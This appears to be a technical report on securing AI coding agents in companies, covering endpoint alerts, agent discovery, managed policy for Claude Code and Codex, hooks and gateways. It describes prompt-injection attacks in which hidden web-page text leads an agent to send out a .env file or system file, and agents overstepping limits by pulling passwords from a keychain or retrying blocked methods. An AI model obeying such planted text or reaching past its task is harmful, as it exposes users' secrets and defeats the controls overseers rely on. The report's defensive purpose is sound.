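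Elastic does nearly the reverse. It publishes a rule that singles out endpoint alerts on programs descended from an AI tool for extra attention. It also advises analysts not to close an alert about a tunnel or a startup program just because Claude or Cursor started it. This makes more work for analysts, on alerts that usually turn out to be harmless. In Fishbein's data, between 77% and 99% of alerts from the noisiest rules for AI activity were benign.

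Security teams can also tune a particular rule so that it no longer reacts to a particular harmless pattern, which is more selective than ignoring an agent altogether. Sophos had already tuned a rule, more than five years old, against a way of formatting commands that attackers used as a mild disguise, because agents turned out to format commands similarly. The Hacker News suggests limiting execution rules according to the parent program, the agent's working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. If the rule had considered the site's reputation, Codex could have fetched Python from the official site without an alert.

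Elastic (2026) reports that narrowing four of its rules for agents reduced noise by 19%, 34%, 74% and 99%. These figures do not measure whether the narrower rules still catch the attacks they were meant for, and each exception gives an attacker something to imitate. A reputable address is also weak evidence of safety. In one of the two package cases at Sophos, a plugin fetched and ran code from GitHub, a site that most developers need.

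A harmless alert may also point to a real weakness. Fishbein found that agents running with their approval prompts off were the largest source of false alarms and the main form of unsafe use. If a team silences these alerts, it may no longer know which agents run without approvals. It would do better to turn that mode off through managed policy, as The Hacker News recommends, which addresses both the false alarms and the unsafe use. Companies that want agents to work overnight may be reluctant to do this unless they have another way to approve actions.

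The third option is to leave the rules alone and let the software block the activity, which protects the machine before anyone has worked out who was responsible. Elastic describes a Cursor session that tried to extract decrypted passwords from the keychain, where a Mac stores them, apparently to find login tokens for a few services. Endpoint controls blocked it. Fishbein reports a similar case in which nothing blocked the agent. It needed one token but copied the entire keychain into a temporary file, briefly exposing every secret in it. No attacker was involved, but another program on the machine could have read the file.

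However, blocking causes problems for the developer. A rule against decrypting browser credentials breaks the browser automation the developer asked for. If the agent keeps trying other methods, as Codex did, each attempt can also trigger a new alert.

Sophos recommends tuning some detection rules to allow for known agents and keeping others because the activity they catch is risky whoever starts it. This is the most convincing of the simple approaches. If an exception for oddly formatted commands turns out to be a mistake, other rules can still catch what the commands do next. A mistaken exception for credential access may let an attacker steal working passwords. Exceptions for startup programs and public tunnels are similarly risky, since both can give an intruder lasting access. Downloads and other cases in between are harder to decide because the right decision depends on what the user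 asked for.

### Adding the request to the record

For those cases, a security team can combine endpoint records with agent telemetry. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket. If the agent then reads SSH keys and contacts an outside server, its actions obviously don't match the request. An analyst who couldn't see the request would see a developer's keys being used on that developer's machine, which could look like ordinary work.

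Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, a Linux tool that makes this connection automatically. It captures the agent's exchanges with the model in unencrypted form and records the system calls that follow. It links the two by following the process tree, looking for actions within a fraction of a second of the model's reply, and matching file names, addresses and commands in the reply with those in the system calls. A second model then reviews the combined record. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly aligns an agent's logged actions with process, file and network events by time.

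In one test, Zheng and colleagues told an agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text. The agent followed the text and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The tool slowed three ordinary development tasks by an average of 2.9%. These results show that the method can work with little slowdown, but they cover a single staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues give no false alarm rate.

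Zaitsev told VentureBeat that observing what an agent does is a solvable problem but judging its intent is not, because language allows deception. CrowdStrike sells a product based on observing actions, but the objection has force, since a hijacked agent may give a plausible reason for each step. The objection is weaker against comparing the user's request with the agent's actions, which doesn't require anyone to trust the agent's explanation. The comparison also doesn't have to prove bad intent. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) aims to detect suspicious combinations of events that each look plausible, such as exposure to untrusted content followed by a missing approval and a privileged tool call, without treating an anomaly as proof of malice.

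The comparison is less useful when the request is vague. If a developer tells an agent to "get the dashboard online", a public tunnel may be what the developer wanted, but the company may still forbid it. The prompt would help an analyst explain Elastic's case, but it would not make the tunnel safe.

Collecting this context also creates new risks. Prompts and results can contain source code and passwords, so a central store of them needs its own protection. The original records are also vulnerable. Hernández and Lo Prete note that agents keep session data in folders that any program under the same account can access. The attackers in the Huntress case deleted more than 40 system log files, and an intruder could also delete an agent's session logs. Promptly copying the records off the machine reduces that risk. Hooks can supply some of the same context before an action takes effect.

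## How does a company find its agents and put them all under one policy?

A security team must know that an agent exists before it can tune a rule for it or read its session records. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that a Fortune 500 company switched on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints, of which it had approved 300. The figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells the discovery tool and used them to open a product launch. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without permission.

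The number also depends on what counts as one agent. Microsoft's Defender inventory counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. Claude Code running in 15 project folders for one user on one laptop is a single entry, but a company that approves Claude Code once and installs it on 6,000 laptops has 6,000 agents. CrowdStrike's gap is alarming if both figures count installations, but much less so if the 300 are approved products or projects.

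Andrew Obadiaru, security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that no tool solves the problem alone and that the first step is to identify the agents and map them to their effective permissions. That order makes sense because a company cannot send a policy to an agent it doesn't know about.

### What discovery looks for

Agents come in several forms, and each leaves different traces on a machine. Claude Code and Codex can run as command-line tools, while ChatGPT and Claude have desktop apps. Cursor is a code editor built around an agent, but Cline is an extension inside an ordinary editor, so a list of installed applications might show the editor and not Cline. Local model runtimes such as Ollama run the model on the laptop, so a company that watched only traffic to AI providers could miss them. An MCP server may be just an entry in an agent's configuration file that gives a command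 to run or an address to contact.

Microsoft Defender, an endpoint security product, looks for all of these. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced a preview in June that recognised more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS. By November the feature recognised more than 60 and was out of preview, according to Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026). Discovery starts automatically on machines that already report to Defender, if the company has the right licence.

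For the developer with the failing rounding test, the inventory might show Claude Code, its version and process, the laptop, the user, and the dates when Defender first saw the agent and last updated the entry. Microsoft also lists configuration signals, including the agent's integrity level (Windows' measure of how much a process may change on the machine), its auto-approve status (whether it can act without asking), and the MCP servers in its configuration. Auto-approve status is probably the most useful of these, since Fishbein found that running agents with approval prompts off was the main form of unsafe use.

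Defender also maps each agent to the resources its user's account can reach. Shteinberg gives the example of a ChatGPT desktop app on a machine tied to a single Amazon cloud account. The app has no cloud permissions of its own, but through that account it could reach stored files, an encryption key and virtual servers. A security team can turn a search like this into an alert, for instance whenever a new agent with a risky configuration appears on the machine of someone with privileged access.

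These signals describe what an agent could do. A developer may have configured an MCP server months ago and never used it, and the map shows everything the user's account can access, most of which the agent may never use. The inventory is therefore better for deciding which laptops to check first than for judging what happened on them.

Coverage also has gaps. Microsoft's preview documentation required Defender's own antivirus to be the active one, which would exclude machines that rely on a competitor's. Microsoft names only Windows and macOS, while many servers and remote developer machines, including Uber's, run Linux. The endpoint management vendor Tanium says its new product, AgentSight, also covers Linux, browser extensions and local models (Sugue, 2026, *Tanium launches AgentSight to govern AI tools on endpoints*). (The product shares its name with Zheng and colleagues' research tool.)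 Lists of known products also go out of date quickly, and Defender's roughly tripled in five months.

Uber had the same problem with its sensor, which reads the records that agents keep on the machine. The first version handled Cursor, Cline and Claude Code, and Uber later added Codex, Gemini and Warp. Li and colleagues say new tools kept arriving with different local formats. The sensor also collects MCP server configurations, installed packages, skills and the instruction files in project folders, all of which affect what an agent can do or tries to do.

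Besides reducing risk, Uber's rule that every new agent needs a security review probably gives the team time to add the new tool's format to the sensor before thousands of people depend on it. The review covers only the agents that somebody submits, so Uber still needs discovery to find the rest. Uber does not force everyone onto one agent, and by default it monitors personal use of agents without blocking it. Staff who can get a tool approved, and who don't expect trouble over a private question, have less reason to use something the company can't see.

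A laptop inventory would miss most hosted agents, so a company has to combine it with records from each provider. Defender's inventory includes agents built on Microsoft's cloud platforms and on supported platforms from other companies. Microsoft (2026) says that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its agent management product, since May 2026.

Once the company has a list of its agents, it can approve each one, remove it or send it for review. According to Digital Matters, Microsoft is previewing a control in Intune, its MDM product, that marks a device as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent. The company then puts the approved agents under managed policy.

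### Four routes for one Claude Code policy

Anthropic's example of a managed policy blocks the agent from reading two files, turns off the mode that skips approvals, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from any other source. Without the last setting, developers can add their own entries to the list of actions that need no approval. Some managed values are only defaults. For example, a managed choice of model decides which one a session starts with, but the developer can pick another unless the administrator also restricts the list of available models.

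A company can deliver such a policy in four ways. When several are present on one machine, Claude Code checks them in this order:

| Rank | Route | Where the policy is kept | Who can change it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote settings, from Anthropic's admin console or the company's own gateway | On a server, with a copy on the laptop | The organisation's designated administrators |
| 2 | MDM or operating-system policy | macOS managed preferences or a protected part of the Windows registry | An administrator of the machine |
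| 3 | Managed settings file | A protected system folder | An administrator of the machine |
| 4 | User part of the Windows registry | The user's own settings store | The user |

By default, Claude Code uses the first policy source that sets anything and ignores the others. Suppose the security team uses MDM to install 40 rules on every laptop, and a colleague later opens the admin console to set a default model for the company. At the next fetch, Claude Code finds a remote policy containing that one setting and stops applying nearly all of the 40 rules. It doesn't warn anyone that it skipped a source, and the MDM system would still correctly report that its profile is installed.

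A few settings are exceptions because Claude Code reads them from every source an administrator controls. They include the list of forbidden MCP servers, several sandbox locks, and the setting that makes startup fail closed. If the 40 rules included a ban on a particular MCP server, recent versions would still enforce it, but they would not enforce a rule against reading the payroll folder.

Since version 2.1.242, administrators can merge the sources instead. For most settings, the value from the higher-ranked source still applies, but lists combine and locks take their strictest value, so the console's default model and the 40 rules would apply together. The administrator has to turn merging on in the highest-ranked source, so a file on the laptop cannot enable it. Settings in the user's part of the Windows registry never merge with other sources.

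Merging also has a risk, because it combines permissions as well as prohibitions. If an old file on some laptops allows agents to run a deployment command without asking, merging would restore that permission. Anthropic therefore advises merging only if administrators control every lower-ranked source. The default may be better for a company where one team owns the whole policy, since that team can read one document and know nearly everything that applies. If a security team and a platform team both write settings, either can too easily cancel the other's work under the default, and merging seems safer once somebody has removed the old files.

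### Requirements and defaults in Codex

Codex distinguishes rules from suggestions more explicitly. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements, which users cannot override, and managed defaults, which set the starting values for each launch. If the company requires approval prompts and a developer starts Codex with prompts off, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the developer. If prompts are only a managed default, Codex starts with them on, but the developer can turn them off until the next launch.

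The difference between a default and a requirement matters most for unattended work. If prompts are only a default, a developer can turn them off at six and leave the session running all night without them. A company that wants a limit to hold while nobody is watching therefore has to make it a requirement. Defaults are better suited to conveniences and to settings that developers have good reason to change.

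Requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, from MDM on a Mac, or from a system file, in that order of priority. Codex merges the three field by field. In the case of the 40 rules, a cloud policy that sets only one unrelated field would leave all of the MDM rules in force. But if two sources set the same field, the higher-priority one replaces the other, even if it contains only an empty list. OpenAI also lets administrators assign cloud requirements to groups, but only the first matching group counts. A contractor on the payments team who belongs to two groups gets the first matching group's rules, and Codex doesn't fill any gaps from the other group.

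GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) describes a third system, a policy file for Copilot that a company keeps in a private repository and that Copilot refreshes every hour. Anthropic's Claude Code uses a file with the same name, but its location and settings are different, and neither file governs the other product.

To put its agents under one policy, a company writes each rule once and translates it into the settings of each approved agent. A rule that no agent may skip approvals becomes one setting in Claude Code, a list of permitted approval policies in Codex and another setting in Copilot. The translations may not match. GitHub (2026) notes that its control over skipping prompts applies only to clients that a person uses interactively, so it does not cover Copilot's cloud agent. In the same announcement, GitHub warns customers that their governance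 is "only as strong as its least-covered surface". Each additional agent requires another translation that the company must write, test and keep current, which is a reason to approve few of them.

### One change across 10,000 laptops

A policy change also takes time to reach every laptop. Suppose a company manages Claude Code on 10,000 laptops through remote settings. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, an administrator adds a rule that forbids agents to push code. At that moment, 6,000 laptops have a session open, 2,500 are on but have no session, 1,400 are off or offline, and 100 are new and have never run Claude Code. The numbers are invented, but Claude Code's behaviour in this example follows Anthropic's documentation.

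Open sessions check for new settings once an hour. If the checks are evenly spaced, a rule published at 10:00 reaches about 3,000 of the 6,000 laptops by 10:30 and nearly all by 11:00, with an average wait of half an hour. An agent that makes 300 tool calls in a ten-hour night would make about 15 in that half hour. The delay hardly matters for a routine rule, but it is too long if the company is trying to stop an attack already under way.

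The 2,500 idle laptops pick up the rule during their next session. Claude Code starts with its last saved copy of the policy and fetches the new one in the background, so the old rules can still apply for a short while. The 1,400 offline laptops keep the old policy until they reconnect. This is harmless for most of them, because a laptop that can't reach the network can't reach Anthropic's model either.

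Sessions that stay open for days or weeks still check for policy changes every hour. Most changes, including the new rule against pushing code, reach them without a restart. Some, such as a new default model or a new destination for telemetry, take effect only at the next launch. An administrator can also set a minimum version of Claude Code, which prevents older versions from starting but does not end sessions that are already running.

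The rollout would have been slower if the administrator had added a hook instead. A hook runs a command on the developer's machine, so in an interactive session Claude Code first asks the developer to accept it. A developer who has left an agent working in a terminal overnight may not see the request until morning. If the developer refuses, Claude Code exits. In a run that cannot show the request, such as an automated job, the new settings apply for that run only. An MDM profile avoids the delay because the approval step applies to remotely delivered settings.

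The 100 new laptops have no saved policy. When a developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings. If they haven't arrived by then, it opens the session and keeps trying, which leaves a brief period without the remote rules. If the fetch fails altogether, the session continues without them and displays a warning. Any MDM policy on the laptop still applies.

### What failing closed would cost

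Now suppose that Anthropic's settings service is unavailable from noon until two, while the model itself still works. By default Claude Code fails open. An administrator can make it fail closed at startup with a single setting, so that it exits unless it has just fetched the current policy. The two choices lead to these results:

| Situation during the outage | Fail open | Fail closed at startup |
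|---|---|---|
| A session is already open | It continues on the policy it has | The same, because the setting affects only launches |
| A developer starts a session on a laptop with a saved policy | It starts on the saved policy, which may be out of date | Claude Code exits |
| A developer starts the first session on a new laptop | It starts without remote rules, though any MDM policy applies | Claude Code exits, if MDM has already delivered the setting |
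| A session connects in a way that never fetches remote settings | It starts | It also starts |

If developers and scheduled jobs try to start 2,000 sessions during those two hours, failing closed blocks all of them. If the attempts are evenly spaced, the average delay is one hour, for a total of 2,000 session-hours. Developers can do other work while they wait, so the company loses fewer than 2,000 hours of labour. The block may disrupt scheduled jobs more, because they won't run unless something retries them later.

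The benefit of failing closed depends on which rules the blocked sessions would otherwise have used. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 were first launches and the other 1,980 had a saved policy. Most of the 1,980 would already have had the 10:00 rule, because their laptops picked it up before noon. Failing closed would then have blocked 2,000 sessions to prevent 20 from running without remote rules, and some others from running on rules a few hours or days old.

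Most companies can close the more serious gap with less disruption by putting their basic rules in an MDM profile, which applies from the first launch. They then have to repeat those rules in the remote policy or turn on merging, because otherwise the remote policy will replace the profile when it arrives. Failing closed makes more sense on machines with access to production systems or customer records, where a missed rule could do more harm than a lost afternoon of work. Anthropic lets companies on its Enterprise plan give different groups different remote settings, and a company can also use MDM to send the stricter setting only to those machines.

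If Anthropic's whole service went down, agents using remote settings would stop working however the company had configured startup, because they send their model requests to the same address the settings come from. For some organisations, Anthropic can also require settings to load before a session starts, even if the administrator has not asked for this.

Codex handled a similar failure differently, according to OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation. It looked for an unexpired saved copy of the cloud requirements, then tried the service several times, and continued without those requirements if both failed. Expiry reduces the risk of running on very old rules, but if the saved copy expired during an outage, Codex would have no cloud rules. This behaviour can change between releases, so a company should disconnect a test machine to see what its own version does.

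The policy can also be faulty. If an administrator uses MDM to send all 10,000 laptops a settings file with a missing bracket, Claude Code will not start on any of them, even if a valid remote policy is available. Smaller mistakes do less damage. Recent versions of Claude Code generally treat a lock with an unreadable value as switched on. If they cannot read a list of forbidden actions at all, they don't apply the list of permitted actions either, so that permissions never apply without the restrictions written alongside them.

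Anthropic makes exceptions where strictness would do harm. Claude Code ignores an invalid minimum version, because enforcing it might lock everyone out, and an invalid instruction to disable all hooks, because obeying it would disable the company's own. If the operating system denies Claude Code access to a settings file, and no other source supplies a policy, sessions start without one. A mistake in file permissions can therefore leave a laptop without a policy. A missing bracket is more disruptive because it stops the agent completely, but the administrator is much more likely to hear about it. Testing each change on one machine first would catch either mistake.

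### Sessions and machines outside the policy

A policy applies only to the harness it was written for, even if it is correct and arrives on time. Anthropic says its managed settings apply only to Claude Code. They don't cover a developer who calls the same model from another program, or anyone who installs an agent their company doesn't know about.

Where the session runs matters as well. Cowork, a part of the Claude desktop app, runs its sessions on Claude Code but takes its policy from different places:

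| Type of session | Reads remote settings from Anthropic's console | Reads MDM policy or file on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal, editor or desktop app | Yes | Yes, but by default only if no remote policy exists |
| Claude Code on Anthropic's hosted machines | Yes | No |
| Cowork directly on the laptop | No | Yes |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine on the laptop | No | No |
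| Cowork on Anthropic's hosted machines | No | No |

A company that relies on only one route will miss something. An administrator might require Cowork to run in the virtual machine so that it is isolated from the rest of the laptop, but this also puts the session out of reach of the laptop's policy. Anthropic separately enforces restrictions on plugin sources when a Cowork user adds one through its website or app, but these restrictions are a small part of what a policy can contain.

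Automated jobs can also fall outside the policy. A build pipeline often signs in with an access key. If the key comes from Anthropic's developer console, it belongs to a different organisation from the company's Claude subscription, so settings from the subscription's admin console do not reach the job. The company can give the job a sign-in token from the subscription's organisation or put a settings file on the machine that runs it.

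The policy is harder to enforce on employees who have administrator rights on their own laptops, as developers often do because they need to install software. They can edit the MDM policy or settings file where it is stored. MDM systems can restore the original on a schedule, which corrects accidental changes, but any edit stays in effect until the next run. Remote settings are more resistant in one respect, since an edit to the saved copy lasts only until the next successful fetch. But Anthropic describes remote settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights.

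Managed policy is therefore good at preventing mistakes and keeping thousands of cooperative developers on the same settings. It gives much less protection against an employee determined to bypass it, or against malicious software that has gained administrator rights. For those cases, the company needs limits enforced outside the harness.

### Checking that a policy is in force

When a developer reports that a rule isn't working, two commands on the laptop can usually show why. The first, `/status`, shows which source Claude Code is using and, in recent versions, which sources it found and skipped. For the 40 rules, it would show the remote settings as the source and the MDM policy as skipped. If the line for managed settings is missing, Claude Code has found no policy that sets anything.

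The second command, `claude doctor`, lists the entries that Claude Code dropped because they were invalid. It also reports whether the remote fetch succeeded, failed or never ran, and gives the reason. A failure means there is a problem with the network or the service. If Claude Code skipped the fetch, the session is probably using another cloud provider or a different model address, and the company must deliver the policy by MDM instead. For Codex, OpenAI suggests restarting the program and checking that its startup summary shows the managed values.

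A more direct test is to ask the agent to do something harmless that the policy forbids, such as reading a dummy file in a blocked folder. This tests every step from delivering the policy to enforcing it. The request should look ordinary enough that the model attempts it and the harness has to block it. The model might decline an obviously suspicious request by itself, and the administrator then wouldn't learn whether the policy works.

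These checks work on one machine at a time. Across a fleet, the MDM system can report which laptops have the profile, but not whether Claude Code is using it. Anthropic's audit log records changes made to the settings in the console, not whether they reached the laptops. The company can compare its policy with Defender's inventory, which is independent of both. If the policy turns automatic approval off and Defender lists 300 laptops where it is on, the company can investigate those laptops. Some of the entries may be out of date, but others may be laptops where another source of settings takes precedence.

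### How much is covered?

The gaps multiply. Suppose that a company's discovery tools find 90% of its agents, that 95% of those are on managed machines, and that the policy is in force for 98% of the agents on managed machines. The share of all agents that the company knows to be covered is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.838,

or about 84%. Each figure sounds high, yet roughly one agent in six is outside. Out of 10,000 agents, counted in Microsoft's way, 1,000 are undiscovered, 450 are on unmanaged machines and 171 are on managed machines without a working policy. A dashboard that covered only managed machines would show 98%.

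With the same numbers, getting the policy to work on every managed machine would raise coverage to 85.5%, while finding 95% of agents instead of 90% would raise it to about 88%. Improving discovery may therefore be the better use of effort. The 88% assumes that the newly found agents would be as easy to manage as the others, which may not be true, since an agent that discovery has missed is more likely to be an unusual product or to run on an unusual machine.

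The 90% is also the hardest of the three figures to measure, because nobody can count the agents that discovery has missed. A company can estimate it by checking the inventory against a second, separate method. If network records show 2,000 agents contacting AI providers, and 1,800 of them are in the endpoint inventory, the inventory has found 90% of that group. This is a fair estimate for all agents only if the two methods don't tend to miss the same ones. An unlisted agent that uses a local model might appear in neither the network records nor the inventory, and the true share would then be lower.

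On the other hand, the calculation counts every undiscovered agent as uncovered, although some are covered. An MDM policy for Claude Code applies to every copy on the laptop, including any that the inventory missed, but it doesn't cover an unknown product. The percentage also gives every agent equal weight. An uncovered 16% made up of test laptops is much less serious than one that includes machines that can change the production database, so a company should calculate the figure separately for those machines.

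## What can be checked inside the agent's own loop?

Permission rules compare an agent's action with a list written in advance. Hooks let a company examine content as well, because at set points the harness pauses, passes a prompt, tool call or result to another program, and waits for a response. A company can also inspect the traffic between an agent and its model or tools by routing it through a gateway or intercepting it on the laptop.

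### How a hook works

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* follows one hook through a Claude Code session. The hook is a short script meant to stop destructive commands, registered to run before a tool call. The model then requests a shell command that would delete a build folder.

1. The harness holds the command and checks whether a hook applies. This one applies only to shell commands that delete files, so a test run would not start the script.
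2. The harness starts the script and sends it a structured record containing the tool's name and the full command.
3. The script finds the options that delete a whole folder without confirmation. It returns a decision to deny the call, with a reason.
4. The harness cancels the command and gives the model the reason. The loop continues.

If the hook script finds nothing wrong, it can end without returning a decision. Claude Code doesn't treat this as approval, so the call still has to pass the ordinary permission rules. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook's approval cannot override a rule that forbids the action, but its denial holds even in the mode that skips approvals. A company can therefore use hooks to block certain actions during an overnight run with approvals switched off.

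A hook can also change what passes through it. In an example from Cursor's *Hooks*, a hook replaces a command that installs packages with one that installs only the exact versions recorded for the project. For MCP tools, a Cursor hook can replace the result before the model receives it, so a company could remove a customer's phone number from a ticket. But a hook that runs after a tool call cannot undo the call. If the agent has emailed a customer, the hook can only inspect the confirmation.

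The outside program may be a few lines of pattern matching or another language model, and it catches only what the people who wrote it anticipated. The script in Anthropic's example would not stop an agent from emptying the same folder with an internal company tool. Uber found that it had internal tools that its agents' built-in checks did not cover.

Hooks can also break. By default Cursor fails open, so if a hook crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer, the action goes ahead. An administrator can make an individual hook fail closed, but this helps only if Cursor tries to run it. In August 2026 a user reported on Cursor's forum, in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, that one version of the command-line agent for Windows ignored the hooks in the user's own settings and read files that those hooks should have protected, even though they were set to fail closed. A single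 report doesn't show how common the problem was, but it is a good reason to test the hooks again with a harmless but forbidden request after every update, since the vendor may update the agent when the company's policy hasn't changed.

Companies usually deliver hooks through managed policy, and Claude Code has a setting that blocks most hooks from other sources. Without that setting, developers can add their own hooks but can't remove the company's.

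### A web page with hidden instructions

Microsoft Defender's runtime protection for local agents uses hooks to look for prompt injection. It inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each result. Suppose the agent fixing the rounding test fetches a software library's documentation, and the page contains hidden instructions to read the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and send the contents to an outside address. Microsoft's documentation gives almost the same example.

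The harness first passes the fetch request to Defender, which has no grounds to block a request for documentation. The harness downloads the page and passes the text to Defender as a tool result. Defender detects the hidden instructions and blocks the agent before any data leaves the laptop. The developer gets a message in the agent's window and a Windows notification, and the security team gets an alert.

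If Defender missed the hidden text, it could still catch the attack when the model requested the file or tried to send it. The later check may be harder because a coding agent often has a good reason to open a `.env` file, which makes the file read look less suspicious than the hidden instructions.

This sequence describes block mode. In audit mode, Defender raises an alert but lets the agent continue, so in an unattended run the attack could succeed hours before anyone read the alert. Microsoft still recommends starting in audit mode on a small group of machines and reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks. That is sensible because its documentation gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms, so a company needs some evidence of its own before it lets the software interrupt developers. During the trial, Defender marks the alerts as informational, so the security team can study them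 without treating each one as a live attack.

In June 2026 the feature supported only Claude Code and GitHub's command-line version of Copilot. According to Appel, who writes about Microsoft's security software, by late November it supported six products: Claude Code, its VS Code extension, the code mode of the Claude desktop app, and Copilot's command-line tool, app and VS Code extension. The list did not include Codex or Cursor. The feature was still a preview for Windows machines that receive beta updates, and Appel advised using it on only a couple of test devices. It would not help on most of the machines Uber monitors, which run macOS or Linux.

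Microsoft says the checks add minimal delay but gives no figure. Its mid-2026 documentation also didn't specify whether the agent continues if a check takes too long. In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, the practitioner pisinger inspected the installed settings and found that Defender had registered five hooks in Copilot's command-line tool, each with a 12-second limit. The settings do not show what Copilot does when that limit is reached, so a company has to test this before relying on block mode.

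Other security vendors use the same access points. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) announced a product that checks prompts and tool activity through Claude Code's hooks and can run alongside a company's existing hooks. The company could therefore have two vendors check the same call, but this would add delay and create more false alarms to investigate.

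### Uber's filter for secrets

Uber's hook addresses the narrower problem of its staff and agents sending credentials to outside companies. Before a prompt goes to Cursor or Claude Code, the hook scans the text and blocks the prompt if it appears to contain a secret. Li and colleagues look for secrets using pattern matching and entropy.

Pattern matching works for credentials with a fixed format, such as access keys that always begin with the same few letters. Entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters, which helps to separate random keys from ordinary words. The usual formula is

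H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by the i-th character. A string of one repeated letter scores 0 bits per character, and "password" scores 2.75. A random key of 40 letters and digits typically scores about 4.8. A threshold between the last two would flag the key and ignore the word. It would also ignore a weak password that a person made up, such as a season followed by a year, which scores about the same as an ordinary word.

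The hook's 206 correct detections and six false alarms give a precision, or share of alerts that are right, of

206 / (206 + 6) ≈ 97.2%.

The hook's 97.2% precision is high enough for automatic blocking, because developers will rarely lose a prompt for no reason. But precision doesn't account for the real credentials the hook missed, and Uber would need that number to calculate recall. The hook caught about 91% of all real credentials if it missed 20, but only about 51% if it missed 200. Uber could estimate recall by planting many kinds of dummy credentials or by having people read a sample of the prompts the hook let through.

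A hook's position also limits what it can catch. A hook that scans only submitted prompts would inspect a password that a developer pastes into a request, but not one in a configuration file that the agent opens later, because the file's contents enter the conversation as a tool result. To cover that case, a company could add a hook on file reads or on results.

Li and colleagues consider simple checks adequate for catching secrets with a fixed form, but not for attacks that a program can recognise only by understanding what a tool does or what company policy allows. In their conference presentation, they also call for real-time guardrails against destructive commands and other data leaks. Outsiders can't yet test Uber's approach directly, because the team left the prevention component out of its open-source release.

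### Elastic's record of 13 million tool calls

A hook can also record activity without blocking it. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company used such hooks to record its own developers' use of Cursor, storing the logs in a product it sells. In the two months after a rollout in May 2026, the hooks recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

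For some events, including shell commands and file reads, Cursor waits for the hook's answer even if the hook only keeps records. Elastic's script therefore approves the action first and writes the log entry afterwards. If logging fails, Elastic loses one record and the developer notices nothing. The company considered blocking actions but decided that a first rollout should not disrupt anyone's work.

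The script itself caused less trouble than getting it to run everywhere:

- Cursor split the path to the script at any space. The usual Mac folder for such settings has a space in its name, so a script stored there never ran, and no error appeared.
- Cursor read the hook settings only at startup. Elastic's deployment tool reported success on every machine while no records arrived, and Elastic had to prompt people to restart Cursor. Cursor's documentation from September 2026 says the program now reloads the file automatically.
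- The Linux machines had no MDM. Cursor's own console could send them a command but not a file, so Elastic packed the script into the command, which checks the script against a digital fingerprint before installing it.
- The first log format stored the same kind of information in different places for different events, which made searching slow. Elastic moved the main fields, such as the command and the file path, to fixed positions.

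Any company could easily miss the second problem, because deployment tools usually report whether a file has arrived but not whether the agent has read it. Elastic advises companies to use a separate inventory to find machines that have Cursor installed but from which no records arrive.

The records showed that agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. Agents also connected to more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Elastic's earlier list had included only the servers that staff remembered to mention. Agents read `.env` files so often that a single read meant little. Elastic suggests comparing each machine with its own history. On a machine that normally has about four such reads a day, 20 in an hour outside the project folder would stand out.

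Elastic decided not to record prompts, model replies or file contents, restricted access to the logs, and told staff what it was collecting before the rollout. It reports no objections to the principle. Without the prompts, an analyst can't compare an agent's actions with the user's request. Uber records prompts, so it has to protect more sensitive data. Elastic's approach may be enough for a company that mainly wants to reconstruct incidents, and staff are more likely to accept it.

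Developers with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the log before it leaves the machine. Elastic points out that it is a warning sign when a machine in active use stops sending records.

### Gateways and network inspection

Hooks run on the agent's machine, and only if the agent's vendor supports them. A gateway is a separate server. A model gateway receives what the harness sends to the model and what the model returns. An MCP gateway sits between agents and the tools they reach through MCP.

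Li and colleagues accept that a gateway is easier to build than Uber's sensor, but they give three reasons not to rely on one. Companies would have to change the programs that connect to MCP servers, gateways do not work with streaming responses, and a gateway receives only part of the context.

The first reason has become weaker, at least for Claude Code, which companies can already run through their own gateway. The second matters most for blocking. A model usually sends its reply in small pieces, so a gateway has to hold those pieces back to check a complete tool call, and the developer waits longer for the first words to appear.

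The third reason is the most convincing. An MCP gateway might receive a request to read a ticket without the prompt that led to it, and it would receive nothing about the shell commands the agent ran before and after. Li and colleagues suggest adding a field to MCP to carry the original request with each call. A model gateway receives more, because the harness resends the conversation, including earlier tool results, at every step. It still wouldn't have the list of packages and MCP settings on the laptop, which Uber's sensor collects.

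Uber also provides the best case for a gateway. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, which summarises a talk by two Uber managers, describes a central MCP gateway in front of more than 10,000 internal services. The gateway requires authentication for sensitive data, removes personal information from tool results, blocks changes to critical services and logs the calls it allows. The foundation promotes MCP, and its article gives no measurements of how well these controls work.

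Uber found a gateway inadequate for understanding what an agent was doing on a laptop, but useful for controlling access to company services. If an agent requests a customer's record, the gateway can remove the phone number whether the request came from Claude Code, Cursor or a support agent on a server. Deleting the hooks on a laptop doesn't affect this. The protection works only if agents can't reach the service another way. An agent that uses an ordinary shell command with the developer's own credentials bypasses an MCP gateway.

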